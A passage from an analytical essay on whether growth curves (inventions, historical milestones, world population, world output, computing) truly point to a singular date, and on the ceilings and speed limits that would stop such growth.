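Ageing could also turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. But in the first version of Solé and colleagues' model, this requires γ to be exactly 1/2 when inventions combine in pairs, and nothing in the model would keep it at that value for more than a century. Another explanation, which needs no fine-tuning, is that inventors mostly improved existing inventions one at a time, giving r = 1.

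The exponential record is strong evidence that patenting does not already follow a hyperbola, but it does not rule out a later explosion. *The TAP equation* includes a model in which modifications of single items add 1 per cent per step, while each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps. At about 17 items, combinations become the main source of growth, and the number of items explodes at around step 210 with essentially no warning.

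### The cost of trying combinations

Some researchers see the TAP equation as a general law. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) argues that it roughly describes how molecules have grown more complex since the Big Bang, species over 4 billion years, and tools since the first stone ones. The evidence is mainly that the curves all show a very long period of slow change and then a sudden rise. This only weakly supports a singularity, because many equations produce the same shape, including the ageing model that ends in linear growth.

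The TAP equation also leaves out the work of trying combinations. Forty items have about a trillion combinations, and a thousand inventors who each tested ten a day would need about 300,000 years to test them all. Long before that, the number of new items per year would depend on how many combinations people can test, not on how many exist. *The TAP equation* suggests adding a limit based on the number of inventors but leaves the idea for future work.

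If a constant share of tests succeed, the number of items grows linearly when the number of tests per year is fixed, and exponentially when it rises in proportion to the number of items. There is again a singular date if testing capacity grows as a power greater than one of the number of items, for instance because inventions both increase the number of inventors and speed up each one's work. Whether there is a singular date then depends on how strongly inventions increase the capacity to invent, rather than on the supply of combinations.

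## Do the milestones of life and history converge on one date?

Some researchers have tried to date a singularity from the history of life. They list major turning points, from the origin of life or even of the galaxy to the internet, and measure the time between them. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and the curves fitted to them become infinite in the late 2020s.

### Two lists of turning points

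Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Geneva, published one of the two main lists in 2002. Ray Kurzweil used it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* but left out the Big Bang. The remaining 27 milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled the other list at about the same time. It has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to 1991, when the communist bloc collapsed and information networks were becoming global.

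Many entries combine several events. Modis's milestone for about 1900, for example, covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane.

To turn such a list into a rate, divide one turning point by the number of years until the next. Modis places the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and the following milestone 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 turning points a year. The social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did this for both lists and fitted a curve to each, with t as the calendar year:

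Modis–Kurzweil list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Both curves are hyperbolas. R², the share of the variation in the rates that a curve explains, is 0.9989 for the first and 0.9991 for the second. The table compares some of Modis's gaps with the gaps the first curve implies.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the curve |
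|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 487 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The rates span eight powers of ten, so even with an R² of 0.999, the gaps between milestones typically differ from the curve by about 20 per cent.

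Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential, and Korotayev objects that it is hyperbolic. Both descriptions are correct, because if each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones but hyperbolically with time. Bellina and colleagues explain this pattern with the TAP equation.

### What the date could mean

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

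Kurzweil, however, bases his 2045 forecast on trends in computing and brain research rather than on the milestones, so a flaw in the milestone lists would not refute it. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) recounts that in 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's charts and found that the next major innovation was due within months. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called this extension invalid and said that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. He added that infinity is not relevant to his idea of a singularity, which he compares to the horizon of a black hole.

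Korotayev thinks the date marks an inflection point, around which acceleration changes to a long slowdown. World population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s, decades before its singular date, and he argues that evolution as a whole has begun to slow in the same way. Korotayev (2022) still held this view in lecture slides. The evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data, since his own milestone curve accelerates up to its last point.

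Modis also expects a slowdown, but he derives it from the milestones. He assumes that all milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to that time, which makes it equivalent to Korotayev's rate. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the added complexity.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares this bell-shaped curve with an exponential one. The exponential curve implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis judged that none had occurred. The bell-shaped curve implied the next ones in 2033 and 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than his forecast. His revised curve puts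 the next one in about 2050.

The data give little support to the falling half of this bell curve. In the 2025 fit, the peak lies between the 13th and 14th milestones, but the fit uses only the first 13. Nobody can calculate a value for the 14th until the 15th has happened. Every data point is therefore on the rising side, and the decline follows from Modis's assumption that all natural growth eventually levels off.

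Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, describes the singularity as a border, or system crisis, that a civilisation has to overcome before it enters a new phase of development. On this reading, the old curve ends there and cannot predict the pace of change afterwards.

### How a list can create the hyperbola

All these interpretations assume that the curve describes history. It could instead come from the way people choose events. Suppose someone picks one event for each power of ten in age, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago:

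| Age of the event | Years to the next event | Rate per year | Rate × age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1/9,000 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1/900 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 90 | 1/90 | 1.11 |
| 10 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

Whatever the events were, the rate is exactly 1.11 divided by the age, which is a hyperbola with its singular date at the present. The same list compiled in the year 1000 would have put the singular date in that year.

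More generally, if each event is q times as old as the next, the gap after an event of age a is a·(1 − 1/q), so

rate = [q/(q − 1)]/a

When each event is twice as old as the next, the constant q/(q − 1) is 2, close to the 2.054 and 1.886 that Korotayev found.

Even if 27 events were spaced at random, with every power of ten in age equally likely to receive one, R² would typically be about 0.96. The real lists are more regular than random spacing would produce. This could reflect a law of evolution, but the people who compile them also tend to merge events that lie close together and look for events to fill long gaps. Modis's 2025 method builds in part of this regularity, because he sorts 128 suggested events into time bins that get proportionally wider further into the past and uses the clusters as his milestones.

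In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests why people might choose events this way without noticing. Individual memories and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods further back in time. For example, the years between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much space as those between four and eight lifetimes ago. Recent events would then always seem to crowd together.

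Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge in about 1540. In Schmidhuber's own list, the intervals halve towards 2040, and he warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see that date.

In reply, Modis accepts that fading memory alone could explain the pattern, but argues that people are unlikely to forget the few most important events in 700,000 years. He adds that the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine his forecasts, and that nobody would have forgotten one of the most important milestones from such a short period.

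This answers the worry about forgotten events, but not the opposite worry that people overrate recent ones. Modis says someone urged him to add Facebook, arguing that it was as important as the internet. He also concedes in his reply that the billions of years before the Renaissance hardly affect the forecast.

The same is true of Korotayev's date. With his constant of 2.054, each gap implies a singularity date equal to the year of the milestone before it plus 2.054 times the gap's length. The gap after the Industrial Revolution gives 2032, the one after modern physics gives 2003, and the one after DNA and the transistor gives 2042. The gap after the Renaissance gives 2106, and the one after agriculture gives about 3500. Older events constrain the date even less, so only the last few gaps place it in the 2020s, and each of those depends on disputable choices.

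Different ways of fitting the same list also give different dates. Panov calculated 2004 for his own list, Korotayev 2027, and Bellina and colleagues 2016, give or take 3 years. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, Bellina and colleagues found 2058, give or take 18 years. But they counted its ages back from 2020, while Modis had counted them from 2000, and correcting this moves their date to about 2038.

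Waiting for the next milestones does not settle the question either. If the internet milestone is dated to 1995, Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list implies further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could nominate the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition by neural networks and the first mRNA vaccines in 2020. Modis counts only the emergence of AI in 2023. Unless a rule for what counts as a milestone is fixed in advance, both can claim that events have confirmed their view.

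### How independent are the two lists?

Korotayev himself had serious doubts about such lists. He changed his mind when two lists he considered independent, one by Modis and one by Panov, gave almost the same equation. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they had no source in common. Modis used only works published in English, and most of Panov's sources were Russian.

The entries in Modis's and Panov's lists also differ, and only the origin of life has essentially the same name and date in both. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. For instance, only Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan.

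These differences show that neither man copied the other. But any two lists whose events are spread roughly evenly across orders of magnitude of age will produce hyperbolas, even if the events differ. The constants agree because the lists are about equally detailed. Removing every second entry from a list in which each event is half as old as the one before would change the constant from 2 to 1.33.

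Both compilers also worked in the early 2000s and ended their lists within a few years of each other. That alone would bring their singularity dates close together, though not within two years. Korotayev attributes the remaining closeness largely to coincidence.

The sources behind Modis's list are less independent than they may seem. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says his data came from fourteen sets of milestones, only one of which covered the whole period with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another set without dates, and Modis added them. A third set consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he says the other twelve sets heavily biased both this set and Boyer's. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the sets as another source and wrote of fifteen independent sources.

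### Counting fossils instead of choosing events

A better test would use a quantity that researchers count by a fixed rule. Alexander Markov and Korotayev tried this in *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend* (2007), using the number of genera (groups of closely related species) of sea animals in the fossil record over the past 540 million years. A hyperbola fitted the numbers better than an exponential or an S-shaped curve. They proposed a feedback loop in which more genera make ecological communities more complex, which in turn supports further diversity.

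No one picked these genera for their importance, but the fossil record has its own bias towards the present. Young rocks are more plentiful and better preserved than old ones. Biologists also know living animals far better than extinct ones. If a genus is alive today and has a single fossil from 50 million years ago, palaeontologists usually count it as present ever since, whereas they count an extinct genus with the same fossil only at that date. This effect, called the "pull of the Recent", raises the count for later periods.

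David Jablonski and colleagues measured the pull of the Recent in 2003 using bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Of 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record, 906 have fossils from the past five million years or so, and would count as present then even if we ignored that they are alive today. The effect therefore explained only about 5 per cent of the rise in bivalve diversity over the past 66 million years.

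Other biases matter more. In 2008, John Alroy and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of marine invertebrate fossils from different periods. This corrected for the larger number of young fossils, and the steep recent rise largely disappeared. Diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice its level of about 400 million years ago, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous period, about 100 million years ago. The hyperbola may therefore reflect the number of available fossils as much as the diversity of life.

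Even if the hyperbola is real, its singular date is far later than the 2020s. A quantity that has quadrupled over the past 300 million years along a simple hyperbola would become infinite 100 million years from now. If it has less than doubled over the past 400 million years, as in the corrected counts, the date is more than 400 million years away.

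## Did world population and output follow a curve with a singular date?

World population roughly followed a hyperbola for about two thousand years, until around 1970. The best-known version of the curve becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but when that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive. World output also accelerated for most of history, and researchers have fitted curves to it that become infinite around the middle of this century. Unlike lists of milestones, population and output figures do not depend on which events someone considers important.

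### The doomsday equation of 1960

Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their percentage growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its percentage growth rate would then rise with its size.

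The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly a simple hyperbola (r is about 2.01). Population doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone by. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

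The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The choice of Friday the 13th suggests the date was partly a joke, though TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said the forecast rested on "earnest and scholarly equations".

The table compares the formula with what happened. The growth rates for 1960 and 1980 are averages for the following decade.

| Start of year | Formula, billions of people | Actual, billions | Formula, growth per year | Actual growth per year |
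|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% | 0.9% |

One day before the singular date, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The forecast fails even allowing for their margin of error, because moving the date to 2032 would still put about 25 billion people on Earth at the start of 2025.

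For more than thirty years, however, the formula underestimated world population. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population began to fall behind in about 1993. By the 1970s population was already growing slightly more slowly than the formula required, but it had started from a higher level and stayed ahead for another two decades, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have missed the failure until then.

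Critics of the paper objected that pregnancy takes nine months, so a population can't double in a week or a day. A minimum generation time like this rules out a singular date in any feedback loop, but it would have limited population growth only near the end of the curve. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If each of them gave birth every nine months and nobody died, population would grow by about a third a year. The formula's growth rate doesn't exceed that until late 2023, when it gives 60 billion people. The real population left the curve half a century earlier, for a different reason.

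Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. Nobody built one, but the average number of children per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper gave only a loose argument for why larger populations should grow faster. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) supplied an economic mechanism in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

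Suppose that the amount of land is fixed. Output is then A·p^α, where p is population and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until output per person is only just enough to keep numbers steady. Better technology raises the population at which this happens:

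growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

If α is 2/3, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, and the growth rate of A is g·p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two steps gives

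dp/dt = [g / (1 − α)]·p²

This is the power law with r = 2, so population becomes infinite at a finite date. There is still a singular date if inventions are less powerful and each one adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In that case r is 1 + α, or about 1.67, which is still greater than 1.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. With that slope and the 3.02 billion people alive in 1960, the equation gives a singular date of about 2023, close to the 1960 forecast. The acceleration began long before modern industry. Population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by about 0.07 per cent between AD 1 and 1600.

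A good fit can't show that ideas were the cause, because other mechanisms lead to the same equation. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the growth by cooperation between people. Bellina and colleagues get r = 2 by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people. That assumption is hard to believe for a whole planet, since nearly all of those pairs never meet.

Kremer therefore looked for separate evidence. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans arrived thousands of years later, and they were. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and, by the account Kremer used,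 could not make fire. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of five regions falling into this order by luck is 1 in 120.

This supports the link between population and technology, but the sizes of the differences fit less well. To reproduce the Old World's population in 1500, Kremer needed a feedback about six times as strong as he had measured in the world data. Even then, the equation predicted only about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36. He suggested that differences in land quality and errors in the early figures might explain part of the gap.

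### How the loop broke

The simple version of Kremer's model assumes that population responds instantly to better technology, but people can have only so many children. As technology improves faster and faster, population eventually can't keep up, and output per person starts to rise.

Rising incomes then change how many children people want. In poor societies, more income usually meant that more children were born and survived. In richer ones, parents' time is worth more, education costs more, and women have better-paid alternatives to raising a large family. Kremer's full model includes this reversal. Population growth speeds up for a long time, but this acceleration eventually makes people rich enough that growth slows down, which prevents a singularity.

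World population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year around 1970 and has since more than halved. Kremer tested whether the relationship had changed at 1970, using data up to 1990 and giving more weight to longer periods, and found little evidence that it had. He still concluded that it had changed, because this slowdown came from higher incomes, unlike earlier ones, which came from wars or epidemics.

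The fall in births broke the link from output back to population, so growth in output now raised incomes instead of the number of people. People still had ideas, and output could in principle have kept accelerating.

### One date for people, output and share prices

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette examined world population and output from the year 0 to 1998, along with stock market indices such as the Dow Jones, which they extended back to 1790 with reconstructed values. All had grown faster than exponentially.

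The data could not determine a date by themselves, so the first test used several preselected dates between 2030 and 2060. For each date, plotting size against the time remaining until then on logarithmic scales gave a reasonably straight line. A computer search for the best date gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P, another American stock index.

They then added waves to the curves to represent the ups and downs of history. The waves become shorter as the singular date approaches. With the waves included, the curves for population and the economic series gave a common date of 2052, give or take ten years.

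The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A curve with waves has more adjustable numbers, so it will fit better whether or not the waves are real. All three dates from the simpler fits also fall outside the range of 2042 to 2062. The series don't follow the same law either, because Johansen and Sornette fitted population directly but took the logarithm of output and share prices first. On their curves, output therefore grows much faster than population near the date. They also warned that inflation made the exact figures for the economic series unreliable.

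They read the date as the centre of a change of regime, comparable to a phase transition, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They argued that the change had already begun when population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their date, or 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. By this reading, slower population growth is a sign that the transition is under way. Faster growth would also have supported the forecast, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

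### Adding chance to the growth equation

Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves to a history full of plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put such shocks into the equation itself. He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y + random shocks

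Here Y is output and s measures how strongly output feeds its own growth. The δ term covers steady losses, such as wear and forgotten skills. B measures how much the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and equals r − 1 in the power law.

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so r is 1.55. Bellina and colleagues' separate fit to output since the year 700 implies nearly the same value, 1.5.

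Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, uses a computer to replay history with different shocks. In one of twenty runs from 10,000 BC, output exploded before 3000 BC. In others it had not exploded by AD 5000. When the simulations started from 2019 output instead, output became infinite by 2047 in half of them, with a 95 per cent range of about 16 years either way. The probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

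Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity merely possible, but it remained almost certain. That near-certainty holds only if the equation is correct. His margins of error account for historical shocks and uncertainty in parameters such as B, but not for the possibility that growth follows some other rule.

Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating the next step. If the model were right, the real values would be scattered evenly through the simulated range. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been in the low part of the range. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

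Roodman still considers the long acceleration informative. Standard economic models usually produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output can feed back into every input, including technology, the modelled economy tends either to explode or to shrink. Roodman infers from this that the world economy may be less stable than it has recently appeared, and that a large acceleration or a collapse is possible. He does not take 2047 literally, because his equation ignores the time new ideas need to spread and because people change their behaviour when conditions change.

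### How well can data fix a singular date?

These studies give dates from the 2020s to the 2070s. Part of the spread comes from the most recent figures. The earlier formula for the singular date can be rewritten to give the years remaining:

1 / [(r − 1) × current growth rate]

For population, r is about 2. At the 2 per cent growth of the 1960s, the singular date was 50 years away, at about 2015. The 1.8 per cent growth of the 1980s moved it to about 2040, and today's rate of just under 1 per cent moves it beyond 2120. For output, with r at 1.55 and growth of 3 per cent, the date is now in the late 2080s. If a quantity is growing exponentially, this calculation always puts the singular date the same number of years ahead.

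The singular date also depends on the estimate of ancient population. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, Kremer used an estimate of 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette mention about 300 million. A simple hyperbola through the 1960 population and each of these figures becomes infinite in about 2024, 2077 and 2176, respectively.

Roodman's method is less sensitive to such errors, because he fits the growth between neighbouring data points and projects forward from the latest one. When he raised or lowered the earliest figures by a factor of nearly three, and later ones by progressively less, his median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Which data he included mattered more. With data going back to one million BC, the median was 2041 if he used one figure per decade after 1950 and 2060 if he used one per year.

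Better data would not remove all of the uncertainty. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which improvements arrive at random and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. Even for someone who knows all the model's parameters, the typical error in predicting the time left until the singularity shrinks only in proportion to that time. If the error is 10 years when 30 years are left, it is 1 year when 3 years are left.

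Von Foerster and his colleagues offered a calculation with a similar pattern as proof that their formula was reliable. Using the population figures of their own times, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink, but so does the time left until the predicted date. As a share of that time, they are roughly a quarter, a quarter and a seventh. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed to be accurate within 10 years, which was again about a seventh of the time left.

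A quantity must also grow a lot before an observer can show that its growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues derived how many improvements an observer must see to tell a rising pace from a constant one. With r at 1.39 and improvements of 10 per cent each, their formula gives about 30 improvements for a 5 per cent chance of error, by which time the quantity has grown about 16-fold. The formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows the original pace exactly, which is not true of historians.

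### A curve or a series of steps?

The long acceleration might be a series of exponentials rather than a hyperbola. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the past two million years as successive exponential phases of hunting, farming and industry. Each phase had a steady doubling time and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Total output accelerates because the faster-growing activity starts small and eventually outgrows the older one.

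An endless series of phases could have a singular date if each phase multiplied output by a similar factor in a hundredth of the time the previous one took, although no single phase has such a date. Hanson suggested that the next phase might double output in a matter of days. But three phases provide only two transitions, which is very little evidence for a fourth phase, let alone an endless series.

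*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) argues against separate phases. It plots 1 divided by output, which gives a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. The line is straight from 1700 until growth slows, with no sign of a sudden take-off from stagnation.

Roodman's checks fit Hanson's phases better than a single power law. If growth stepped up to a faster but steady rate, output should be surprisingly high during the change and surprisingly low later, compared with a curve that keeps accelerating. Roodman found surprisingly high output in the nineteenth century and surprisingly low output since 1990. However, Hanson's description needs more adjustable numbers than a power law, and the data for most of the past twelve thousand years are too sparse to choose between them. The most recent data are the best, and they fit steady growth better.

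Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. He argues that growth accelerated earlier because extra output led to more people, who in turn produced more output, and that it steadied when births fell and this loop ended. If he is right, machines could make output accelerate again by taking over the role that additional people used to play.

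World output shows no such acceleration yet. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found that output's growth rate was settling towards about 2.5 per cent a year and stood at 2.7 per cent in 2014. Since then, growth has mostly been around 3 per cent, apart from the pandemic fall and rebound. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and a singular date of 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026. Output on that curve would rise by about 70 per cent between those years, compared with 23 per cent at a steady 3 per cent a year.

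## What stops a diverging process, and how early does the limit act?

How early a limit acts depends largely on whether it restricts how large a quantity can get or how fast it can grow. World population stopped growing hyperbolically about half a century before the date when the curve would have reached infinity, whereas a thinning neck of water follows its equations until it is a few nanometres wide.

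### Limits on level and limits on speed

If x has a ceiling, its growth slows to zero as it approaches that level, and the curve ends in a plateau. A cap on the percentage growth rate sets a minimum doubling time, and x grows exponentially once its doubling time falls to that minimum. A cap on absolute speed limits how much x can gain in a year, so the curve becomes a straight line once x reaches that speed.

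*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an equation for the ceiling. Ordinary S-shaped growth is exponential growth minus a term that starts tiny and eventually dominates. Ord applies the same correction to faster growth:

dx/dt = f(x) − f(x)²/K

The constant K is very large, so the second term hardly matters at first. Growth stops where f(x) equals K, which is not the same as x reaching K. In the worked case, f(x) is 0.05·x², so a ceiling of one million requires a K of 50 billion. The equation is then

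dx/dt = 0.05·x²·(1 − x²/10^12)

Without the ceiling, x would pass a million about ten minutes before year 20. x passes 100,000 an hour and three quarters before year 20 with the ceiling in place, about a minute later than it would without it. It reaches 83 per cent of the ceiling at year 20 and 99 per cent 17 minutes later.

A limit on speed acts much sooner. Each doubling on this hyperbola takes half the time left before the singular date, so a minimum doubling time of one year takes effect two years before that date, when x is only 10. A cap of 5 units a year on absolute speed, also shown in the table, takes effect at the same moment.

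| Year | No limit | Ceiling of one million | Doubling takes at least a year | Gain of at most 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | infinite | about 830,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | no value | 1 million | about 41,000 | 70 |
| 40 | no value | 1 million | about 42 million | 120 |

With the minimum doubling time, x reaches a million in about year 35. With the cap on absolute speed, that takes about 200,000 years.

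The height of the ceiling has little effect on when it stops growth. Even a ceiling of 1,000 would not take effect until a week before year 20. A speed limit would act as late as the ceiling of one million only if the minimum doubling time were about five minutes.

The order can reverse when growth is only slightly faster than exponential. In the earlier case with r = 1.1 and a singular date in year 200, x passes a million 50 years before that date, when it still takes more than three years to double. A minimum doubling time of one year would not limit growth until x was nearly 200 billion, so the ceiling would act first.

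### Where speed limits come from

One limit on a diverging process is the minimum generation time that Ord expects in AI development, where feedback loops differ greatly in length. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the slower parts stay the same.

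*The Industrial Explosion* notes that robots building robots involves a longer delay than AI improving AI, and estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years. If a quantity could not double in less than four years, its growth could follow the hyperbola in the worked example only until eight years before the singular date, when it would have increased just 2.5-fold.

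### How much computing physics allows

Computing power is a good test of how high a limit can be, because physics limits both its energy efficiency and the energy available for it. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere, and normally ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

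Present chip technology will probably stop improving long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the minimum energy needed to switch a chip's transistors and charge the wires between them. They estimated a 50% chance that energy efficiency will level off before it reaches 200 times that of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. A 200-fold improvement is just under eight doublings, which would take about 20 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years. The 200-fold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

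Wires are a large part of the problem. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but a given length of wire still needs about the same amount. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) likewise finds that limits on space and communication look tighter than those on energy and time. Even in a vacuum, light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

A different technology could go further. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, and compare the resulting limit with today's chips. They also estimate how many more chips the available energy could power, and how much more work AI developers could get out of each chip by improving their software. The table converts their estimates into doublings.

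| Source of growth | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 22 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | a further billion-fold | 30 |
| Better software | 10 trillion-fold | 43 |

The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues start from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, then guess how far better data and algorithms could improve on the brain. Their range is 30 to 56 doublings. They leave out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress much earlier.

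Hardware alone has room for about 70 doublings, which would take roughly a century at 18 months each. In the worked hyperbolic example, the seventieth doubling would end less than a trillionth of a second before year 20, so a ceiling this high is almost no help in forecasting when a hyperbola would stop being accurate. A fairly ordinary speed limit, such as a minimum of one year per doubling, would delay the end of that doubling to about year 84.

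Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible operations, such as turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, erase nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could perform every calculation with reversible operations, so in principle computing need not use up any energy. In practice, a computer has to correct its errors, which means erasing bits.

Quantum mechanics sets a limit that also applies to reversible computers. The faster an operation is, the more energy the computer needs during the operation, even if it can recover that energy afterwards. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated that a one-kilogram computer that converted its entire mass to energy for computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He put the laptops of the time at about 10^10 operations per second, about 135 doublings below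 the limit.

No one is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and removing its errors could take about as much power as the Sun emits. For ordinary matter, whose atoms stay intact, Lloyd estimated a limit of about 10^40 operations per second, or 100 doublings above those laptops.

### Growth at the speed of light

A civilisation that had used up the Sun's energy could look for more around other stars, but it could not expand faster than light. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, it fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time. It meets new material only at the sphere's surface, whose area is proportional to the volume to the power 2/3. Growth therefore follows the power law with r = 2/3 and does not become infinite at any finite date.

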